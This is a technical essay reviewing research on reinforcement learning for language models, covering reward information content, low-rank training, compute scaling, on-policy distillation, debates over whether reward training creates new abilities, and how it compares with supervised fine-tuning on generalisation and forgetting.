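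In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to split problems into sub-questions, rewarding it if a solver then got the answer right at least once. A second copy received these sub-questions as hints on problems where it was doing badly, and then learned to reproduce its correct hinted answers without the hints. Those answers are target texts, but the model wrote them, so the method needed no outside solutions.

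### How small an update is enough

If scores carry so little information, a small number of parameters should be enough to store what reward training teaches. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells access to training software, tested this in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). It used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a compact addition to each weight matrix. At rank 1, the smallest setting, the addition is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

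The company trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 competition problems, sampling 32 answers to each. At one bit per sample, the graders supplied at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 addition to this model has 3 million parameters. By the same count, DeepSeek's R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits over its entire reward training.

Rank-1 training reached the same peak accuracy as training every parameter, on both the competition problems and school mathematics. In a larger experiment with a Qwen model and harder problems, the learning curves for different ranks and for full training were almost identical. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the low-rank versions fell behind after a while, and lower ranks did so sooner.

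That contrast is good evidence that reward training needs less capacity. It doesn't measure how many bits the model absorbed, because even at one bit per parameter, the added parameters could store nearly ten times the estimate.

The shortage of bits is worst in pure memorisation. Suppose a model must learn an arbitrary number between 1 and 1,024. A label supplies all 10 bits at once, whereas random guessing with a right-or-wrong reward takes about a thousand attempts to find the number. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post, reports 60 training runs on a similar task, whose results matched the theory. But a model's existing knowledge can't help it guess an arbitrary number, and developers rarely use rewards for such tasks.

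### Are bits the right unit?

Reward training works much better than the number of bits in a score would suggest. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, reward training can bring strong gains in as few as ten steps, whereas pretraining achieves practically nothing in that many. The essay's explanation is that most of the bits in a text have little to do with the task, while all the information in a score is about the task.

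In the 17 × 6 example, the target text "100 + 2 = 102" had a probability of 0.1, so it carries 3.3 bits. Of these, 1.7 bits identify the right answer, which the model gave 30% of the time, and 1.6 bits identify this way of writing it. A pass-or-fail result carries at most 0.9 bits, all about correctness. In a solution several pages long, wording and notation probably account for most of the bits.

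Another reason the bits from a reward are unusually valuable, Patel grants, is that the score depends on the mistakes the model makes in its own attempt. Even a text that explains how to do a task doesn't show the model how to correct those mistakes along the way.

The essay also argues, less convincingly, that the density of the signal can't be what matters, because supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful samples gives a signal at every token yet does worse in practice than reward training. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is that the grader accepted them. This kind of fine-tuning therefore uses the same pass-or-fail results as reward training but ignores the failures.

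The essay also concedes that a score could never teach a language from scratch. Reward training can only make changes that are a few bits away from what the model already does, so developers first use midtraining to raise the pass rate. Counting bits is therefore a better guide to where reward training will stall than to how much it will achieve on tasks the model sometimes gets right.

### Returns to more compute

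To find out how far reward training goes with more compute, Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). R1-Zero's reward training had taken 100,000, on an older chip. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of 53,000 mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of them, and measured the pass rate on these every 100 steps. After an initial phase, the results followed an S-shaped curve:

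$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here C is the compute spent so far, R₀ the initial pass rate, and A the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for their best recipe, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

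That recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing methods such as CISPO and filters out prompts that give no signal. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. In their comparison with other published recipes, ScaleRL had the highest estimated ceiling, a pass rate of 0.61.

Some choices changed the performance ceiling, while others mostly changed how fast the model approached it. In an early comparison, computing the last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed training at first but led to a higher ceiling. A larger model overtook the small one with a sixth of the compute. Dividing by the standard deviation, a disputed step in GRPO, made little difference. None of these changes added information to the grader's score, so the number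 of bits per sample can't be the only limit.

However, the ceiling is an extrapolation, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute often fits the same data equally well. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then continued the runs to step 350, by which point each had used nearly twice as much compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. Both forecasts were much less reliable on coding and planning tests than on mathematics.

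Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also reports straight-line growth on the model's training tasks, along with smooth gains on tasks it had not trained on. The straight-line growth must eventually slow because a pass rate can't exceed 1, but a good fit doesn't show how soon that will happen.

The starting model also matters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with a lower pretraining loss had a higher pass rate after a given amount of reward training. The relationship was tighter after extensive reward training than before it. This would be expected if training on a score can change a pretrained model only a little.

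### Getting more from each sample

The simplest way to get more information from a sample is to give partial credit. Agashe and colleagues ran five tests on each Q program and used the share that passed as the reward. This reward has six possible values, so it can carry up to 2.6 bits. Ord doubts that even a very finely graded score would give a model more than a few useful bits.

A process reward model scores each step of an answer, so a 20-step answer gets 20 scores, and a wrong answer that began well gets credit for its beginning. The extra information is the step grader's opinion, though, and Patel cites DeepSeek's experience with R1 as evidence that good step graders are hard to build. People or models have to judge the steps, but they don't have to write a solution for the model to copy.

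Written criticism can give a model more information than a single score. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt a task, gave it a judge's critique, and let it try again. They wanted to improve the first attempt, because users usually want a good answer without having to criticise a bad one. Rewarding both attempts in the ordinary way improved the second but did little for the first.

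They proposed two remedies:

- *Self-distillation* trains the model to produce the revised answer directly from the original prompt. The advantage is the revision's reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Comparing revisions only with each other would fail when the critiques work well: if 95% of revisions are correct, all eight in a group will pass about two times in three, and the update will be zero.
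- *Feedback modelling* trains the model to predict the critique, which gives it a signal at every token even when the attempt failed.

Feedback modelling and self-distillation both did better than ordinary GRPO on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Feedback modelling explicitly brings back a target text, the critique, which a person or another model wrote. In self-distillation, the model writes its own target with the judge's help.

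*On-policy distillation*, DeepSeek-V4's final training stage, gives the student a signal at every token it samples. A stronger teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token, and the token's advantage is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the advantage is −2.3 when the teacher's probability is 0.05 and +0.47 when the teacher's probability is 0.8.

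Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a student model that treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on the tokens where its reasoning began to go wrong. The final answer was also wrong but received almost no penalty, because it followed from the earlier reasoning. A pass-or-fail grader would have penalised every token equally.

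The post also quotes a comparison by Qwen3's developers, who started from a small model already trained to imitate a teacher's texts. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Further training | GPU-hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| Reward training | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |
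| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |

The tenfold saving leaves out the resources used to create the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable" because the student can score well only by doing what the teacher would probably do. That protects against a badly written grader, but the student will copy the teacher's faults too.

Of these methods, on-policy distillation is the closest to imitation. It uses the techniques of reward training, but it trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities, so it needs no measure of success at the task. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source software for language models, used it to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with no task reward. The student learned the teacher's shorter reasoning without losing performance.

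Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using on-policy distillation or a similar method. A developer that already has the strongest model has no better one to use as a teacher, but it can use reward training to create several narrower teachers, as DeepSeek did for V4.

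## Does reward training teach a model anything it could not already do?

A developer without a stronger teacher has to rely on what the model finds in its own samples, and researchers disagree about whether that can produce a new ability. AI systems can go beyond the solutions people have written. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős made in 1946. But that model had been through every stage of training, so its success doesn't show how much reward training contributed. Most of the evidence comes from small open models that researchers can test before and after that stage.

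### The argument that training can only reweight

The argument against new abilities runs as follows:

1. Reward training reinforces only outputs that the model has sampled.
2. The model can sample an output only if that output already has some probability.
3. So training moves probability between outputs that the model could already produce.

The conclusion that reward training teaches a model nothing it could not already do is trivially true if "could" means having any chance at all. The softmax function gives every possible text a probability above zero, so even an untrained model could, in this sense, write a correct proof of any theorem. The conclusion is informative only if "could" means succeeding within a realistic number of attempts, such as a few hundred or a thousand, and with that meaning it does not follow.

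One gap in the argument is that the second premise is about the current model, while the conclusion is about the starting model. Suppose a solution needs two unusual moves, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so that it appears once in 10,000 attempts. If the first move also helps on easier problems, training may raise its probability to 1 in 2, and the full solution then appears once in 200 attempts. Over many updates, an output that the starting model would almost never produce can become routine, even though each update reinforces only what the model has just sampled.

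The model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so if training makes it more reliable at multiplication on easy prompts, it will probably be more reliable on hard ones too, including those where every sample failed. These gains compound in long solutions. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it completes all five in 0.24% of attempts. Raising the per-step rate to 70% brings that to 17%.

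Logic therefore leaves room for new abilities, and how often they appear is a question for experiments.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for the reweighting view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, before and after reward training, for k up to 1,024. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all trained with GRPO directly after pretraining. They also tested two programming models and one that solves problems about images.

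The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts (k) grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them in all three areas. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. In a training run done for the study, the pass rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

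Both changes can happen at once because the scores are averages over problems. The table gives an invented example with two problems.

| | Pass rate, problem 1 | Pass rate, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| After training | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Yue and colleagues found that, after training, there were more problems the model solved on nearly every attempt, but also more that it never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that its trained version solved. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's answers, though that check covered only two problems.

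Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, which makes its outputs more varied, recovered only some of the lost coverage. Adding a KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to its starting point, left the single-attempt score about the same and made pass@128 much worse. By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate reasoning that R1 had written, beat its base model at every k.

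These curves are good evidence that ordinary reward training in 2025 narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. They don't show that reward training necessarily narrows that range, and Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, better exploration or tasks with many rounds of interaction might change the result.

### Lucky answers and short training runs

Pass@k counts a correct final answer even if the reasoning is wrong, so lucky guesses can raise the score when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks numbers at random has a 64% chance of guessing the right one within 1,024 attempts.

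*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts a problem as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. A small DeepSeek model judged each solution several times. The paper compares the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained using the DAPO recipe. When only the answer had to be correct, the base model caught up as the number of attempts per problem grew. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024, on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

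The difference was small on easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attributed the Minerva result to training only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Lucky guesses can't account for all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the solutions to the AIME problems that the base model rarely solved, and in five of the six clear cases at least one solution was valid. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes a full test suite, yet base models overtook trained ones on programming too. A judging model may also prefer the tidier reasoning of a reward-trained model, although Wen and colleagues checked some of the judging model's verdicts by hand.

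Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier studies had kept to a single subject and stopped before the model had explored much. They trained for longer and on more kinds of task. According to Wen and colleagues, the model showed new reasoning patterns, but its pass@k still fell somewhat. The ProRL explanation is plausible, but these mixed results don't clearly support either side.

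### Random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. The model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama, including when the reward favoured wrong answers.

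This is surprising because a random reward raises the probability of each output as often as it lowers it, so the average update should be zero. Shao and colleagues attributed the result to clipping, which limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the usual upper limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 can never reach it, since that would require a probability of 1.08. Random updates may therefore reinforce what the model already tends to write, which for this Qwen model included reasoning in the style of computer code.

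Others suspect that the gains come from memorisation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model did so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to training that activates shortcuts to memorised answers. On a benchmark that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards brought stable gains.

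Part of the gain may also come from a baseline that was too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat format sharply reduced the Qwen base models' accuracy, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) warns that small differences in the prompt can substantially shift the starting score. Training that only adapts the model to the format will then look like an improvement in mathematics.

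Memorisation can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found them on newly generated arithmetic problems. The study used two checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly after the start of midtraining. Both learned from the same samples with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the samples came from the earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint never scored above 9.5%, while the later one rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run.

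The best run overstates the effect, because picking it requires knowing the right answers. On average, the later checkpoint gained only 4.5 points from training on those samples, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one. But the same data had different effects on two versions of one model, so something about the starting model matters beyond the quality of its samples. The starting score doesn't capture this difference either, since two other checkpoints both scored 3.5% before training, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

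The results with random rewards most clearly undermine papers that credit a new reward or algorithm with gains by Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 and similar older benchmarks. Without a comparison run on random rewards, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the new reward or algorithm. The same doubt applies to part of the evidence from Yue and colleagues, since a base model that has memorised a benchmark will look unusually capable at large k. This doubt does not apply to their Llama results and is weaker for the newer programming problems.

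### Single steps that add up to long solutions

Testing models on invented problems avoids the difficulty that they may have memorised the benchmarks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, made up four small systems of algebra. In one, each element is three letters that stand for numbers from 0 (A) to 25 (Z), and combining two elements adds them letter by letter, starting again at A after Z. So ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB.

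Qwen, Llama and Gemma models were trained with GRPO on 12,800 one-step problems, then tested on 800 problems that took two to five steps. The base models had failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, 22.6% of those problems had a pass rate of at least 12.5%, and the average pass rate within that 22.6% was about 60%.

Wang and colleagues explain the jump with the arithmetic of the five-step example, in which raising the success rate on each step from 30% to 70% raises the chance of getting all five right from 0.24% to 17%. As evidence, they report that the product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps correlated closely with its accuracy on the whole problem (0.69 to 0.96).

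Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the base model gets. With a success rate of 0.24%, it would solve the problem within 128 attempts 27% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 92% of the time. By the most generous standard that Yue and colleagues used, the base model could already solve it. But a user would notice a great difference between one success in about 400 attempts and one in six. The models had also trained only on one-step problems.

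Llama and Gemma improved most on the single steps they had been bad at, but got noticeably worse at some they had mastered. Qwen's losses were much smaller. Training maximises the average reward, so a model can lose a few skills if it gains more elsewhere.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

The models in that experiment could already carry out a chain of operations. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled more tightly what the model had learned beforehand. They used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, which wraps around at 11, and gave every number a new name. In half of the problems, the model has to find the result of applying several operations to a known number, and in the other half it is given the result and has to find the starting number.

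Krishnamurthy and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,048 worked solutions, each with two to five operations. One version was trained only on solutions that work forwards from the start, another only on solutions that work backwards from the end, and the third on both. They then trained each version with GRPO, either on problems of the same length or on problems with six to nine operations. The table shows accuracy on the longer problems.

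| Solutions seen in fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After reward training on 2–5 operations | After reward training on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model fine-tuned on both strategies at first chose between them at random. Within about 40 updates, it was using forward reasoning when the problem gave the starting number and backward reasoning when it gave the result. Most of its improvement came from this change. The other models had no second strategy to switch to. The backward-only model went from 38.9% to 96.0% on the problems that suit its strategy and stayed at about 12% on the rest. No model developed a strategy that was missing from its fine-tuning data.

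Reward training helped models execute a known strategy better only when the problems were harder. When the problems were as short as those in fine-tuning, it made the two single-strategy models slightly worse.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried problems with three to five parts, where the answer to one part feeds into the next. If the fine-tuning data included some two-part problems, reward training extended the skill to the longer problems. Otherwise, reward training brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the parts separately.

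This seems to contradict the result from Wang and colleagues, but the training differed. Wang and colleagues rewarded single steps, and general-purpose models soon got many of these right. Krishnamurthy and colleagues rewarded only complete chains, and a model with no experience of chaining presumably produced too few correct ones to learn from. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note a similar conflict with 2025 experiments in which reward training did teach models to combine skills, and leave open whether longer training like ProRL can produce entirely new strategies.

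### When a correct step pays off

Even a model that often samples the right solution may not learn it. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, treat a solution as a series of choices among skills the model already has. Training uses only the samples that pass. Whether it makes a choice more common depends on what they call the task-advantage ratio:

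$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{the model makes this choice})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{it makes any other choice})}$$

Above 1, the average update favours the choice, and below 1 it works against it.

They give an example in which training fails to reach the best policy. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits without using the prompt. The grader always accepts "1, 1", accepts "2, 2" only when the prompt is 1, and rejects everything else. The best policy is therefore to write 1 both times. Suppose the model initially writes 1 with probability p at each position. If it starts with 1, it succeeds with probability p. If it starts with 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Starting with 1 therefore succeeds more often only if p is above 1/3.

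With p = 0.3, the model writes the ideal answer in 9% of its samples. Training still moves it towards "2, 2", which is right half the time, and it stays there. This happens because the model usually follows a correct first digit with a wrong one, and so fails.

Barzilai and colleagues prove that when every correct step raises the chance of success by some minimum factor, the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps in the solution. A solution ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many updates.

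Problems that give no credit for being nearly right are far harder. Suppose the model has to multiply certain numbers in a row of 1s and −1s without being told which ones. A wrong selection gives the right product half the time, whether it has one mistake or ten. If the model starts by choosing at random from a row of 20 numbers, a correct choice gives it an advantage of only 1 in 524,288, and the training time grows exponentially with the length of the row.

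Most mathematics problems are probably more forgiving, since a mostly correct solution is more likely to end in the right answer than a mostly wrong one. The theory can't show whether training creates new basic skills, because it assumes that the skills stay fixed and training changes only how the model selects among them. It does explain why the same reward can work on one base model and fail on a slightly weaker one.

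### Adding a few written solutions

A model learns nothing from reward training on problems it never solves. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues added a small number of solutions from a teacher model in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026). In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per training problem to find which problems the model solved easily, rarely or never. The teacher then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the limit of the model's ability. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, then trained it with GRPO on problems chosen to be hard but within its reach.

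The tests covered five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Compared with the base models, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting each model separately. The curriculum made 226 of these solvable, but the number of unsolved problems fell by 188, to 350, so 38 problems that the base models had solved must have become unsolved.

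The results of ordinary reward training varied widely around the average. On AIME 2025, the training raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. On MATH-500, it lowered Llama's pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4%. So the narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported is common but not universal.

The cause of the curriculum's gains is unclear. The study did not include a model trained on the teacher's solutions without reward training, so the new reasoning may have come mainly from those solutions. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. The DeepSeek model in the study solved no AIME 2024 problem on its first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts, yet Wen and colleagues considered the same model good enough to judge AIME solutions. The test conditions, perhaps a limit on answer length, may have lowered its scores, and some of the improvement may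 have come from adapting to those conditions.

### Rewarding variety

If reward training narrows the range of a model's outputs, a developer can change the reward to favour variety. The simplest way is to add a bonus for unusual outputs, but a useless output can then score well just for being unusual.

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores samples in groups. A group's score is its average reward multiplied by a measure of how many different strategies it contains, as judged by another language model. Each sample's advantage is the average advantage of the groups it belongs to.

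Suppose a model produces four samples, three correct ones that use algebra and a wrong one that uses geometry. Each group of three samples gets a score equal to the fraction that are correct times the group's variety, which is the number of different strategies divided by three. The all-algebra group scores 1 × 1/3, or 0.33, and any group with the geometry attempt scores 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44. The wrong attempt therefore gets a small positive advantage, whereas GRPO would have discouraged it. This gives the model a chance to keep working on a strategy that hasn't succeeded yet.

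On mathematics tests, the method improved pass@k by up to 20%, but it can't begin to improve the model on a problem the model never solves. If every sample is wrong, the average reward is zero, so every group scores zero no matter how varied its samples are.

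## Does learning from its own samples make a model generalise better and forget less?

Reward training differs from supervised fine-tuning in both the source of the text, which is the model itself, and the training signal, which is a score. Researchers have credited this combination with making new skills carry over better to unfamiliar situations and doing less damage to old skills. To find the cause of either benefit, researchers need to vary the source of the text and the signal separately, which the best-known comparison did not do.

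### New rules for the same task

Chu, Zhai and colleagues made that comparison in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the new values. In a navigation task, the model learned to steer through city streets with compass directions, then had to use "left" and "right" instead.

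Both kinds of training started from the same briefly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of compute. The table shows success under the changed rules. For navigation, success means the share of single steps that were correct.

| Task | Starting model | More supervised fine-tuning | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, cards as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
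| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reward training helped in every setting, but in the card game it added only three or four points. Most of the difference between the two methods arises because the supervised models' performance collapsed. The reward-trained model could also revise its answer after feedback from the grader. Its gain under new card values was 6.0 points with ten rounds of feedback and 0.5 with one.

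Reward training also depended on supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Without it, every run on the card game failed because the model rambled and the grader could not extract an answer to score. But after too much supervised fine-tuning, reward training could not restore the model's ability to follow new rules.

### Instructions that never change

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The Sokoban models learned the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the prompts renamed these commands, for instance to 1, 2, 3 and 4, the models' success fell to zero.

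Lin and colleagues suspected that the models could still do the task but were ignoring the instructions, which had been identical in every training example. To check, they gave the models prompts with the new rules but graded the answers by the old ones. The Llama model scored 90% on Sokoban and 68% on the card game, close to its 92% and 71% on the ordinary versions, so it was still playing well by the old rules.

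The remedy was to vary the rules during training and state them in each prompt. Lin and colleagues also tried target texts that included written reasoning. These are the results for Llama on the card game:

| Training | Original rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Answers only, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
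| Reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| Reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Reward training | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

So raising the likelihood of target texts does not by itself make a model memorise. But the supervised models were imitating a product of reward training. Lin and colleagues took the reasoning from a Qwen model they had first trained with a reward on the same task, and kept only its correct answers. The Sokoban comparison is also less informative than it looks, because the reward-trained Llama scored only 43% on the puzzles it had practised.

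### Matching the number of samples

Comparisons are also often uneven because supervised fine-tuning trains on one solution per problem, while GRPO trains on a whole group. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other tasks, including science questions and planning. GRPO, with eight samples per problem, raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did about as well on mathematics but worse on the other tasks. That gap was smaller when the solutions came from the reward-trained model than when they came from a larger and stronger one.

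Hou and colleagues then matched the supervised data to what the GRPO run had used. With about 39,000 correct solutions, the supervised model did almost as well as the reward-trained one on the other tasks. Adding 98,000 solutions with wrong answers brought it level, perhaps because many of them contain sound intermediate steps. Supervised training on the best mixture, 90% from the reward-trained model and 10% from the larger one, beat reward training.

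Part of the original gap may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model trained on one solution per problem from the larger model scored 1.1%, compared with 9.2% for the untrained model and 45.7% for the reward-trained one. A score so far below guessing suggests that the scoring software could not extract most of the model's answers. This test alone accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two trained models' twelve-task averages.

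The choice of problems also matters. Dropping the problems that the GRPO run never solved made the supervised model generalise better, even though it cut the dataset from about 15,000 examples to 10,000. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studied models that handle images, likewise attributes the better generalisation of reward training to an implicit filter for problems of medium difficulty. GRPO applies this filter automatically, because a problem provides no training signal when all its samples get the same score.

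The result can also depend on when performance is measured. According to *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), performance on unfamiliar versions of a task peaks early in supervised fine-tuning and then declines, and later reward training mostly restores what was lost. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found instead that, with long written reasoning, performance dipped at first, then recovered and passed the starting level.

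I think the slogan holds only as a point about data. Training on a narrow, uniform set of target texts makes a model brittle, while reward training produces varied solutions to suitably hard problems without anyone collecting them. Nothing here shows that likelihood training can't generalise equally well. But most of the best target texts in both rebuttals came from reward-trained models, so neither shows that a developer could have skipped reward training.

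### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used either supervised learning or a reward to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For mathematics and chemistry, the supervised versions imitated correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The reward-trained versions used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. The researchers measured forgetting with six benchmarks, covering skills such as common sense and programming.

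Training settings affect how much a model learns and forgets, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs. The reward-trained models improved on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. The supervised models matched them on the new task only by getting worse at the old ones, most sharply in mathematics. Supervised models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, tested on chemistry, showed the same trade-off.

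To find out what determines forgetting, the researchers used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They trained it first on small sets of pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, and then on the digits alone. In both stages, the digit task was only to tell even from odd, so any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit. One supervised version learned to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while the reward-trained version could learn any correct answers. The researchers measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing pictures.

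The KL divergence between the original network and the trained one, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting best. A simple curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the network. Measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out ideal labels for supervised training, which were always correct but otherwise as close as possible to the network's existing predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reward training did. So reward training protects old skills because it tends to find solutions near the starting model, and supervised training does the same if its targets are close to that model's predictions.

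A further experiment, on the chemistry questions, separated the effect of the text's source from the effect of using wrong answers. SimPO, a relative of DPO, learns from pairs of correct and incorrect responses.

| | Learns from correct outputs only | Also learns from incorrect outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Text from other models | supervised fine-tuning: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |
| The model's own samples | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: less forgetting | GRPO: less forgetting |

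The source of the text made the difference, and pushing down wrong answers did not.

### Why a model's own samples keep it close

The 17 × 6 example shows the reason. The model starts with a probability of 0.2 for "102" and 0.1 for "100 + 2 = 102", and everything else it writes is wrong. If it learns to always write "100 + 2 = 102", its KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. If it learns to always write "102", the divergence is 1.61 nats. The smallest divergence for a model that is always right is ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, which it reaches by keeping the two answers in their original two-to-one ratio.

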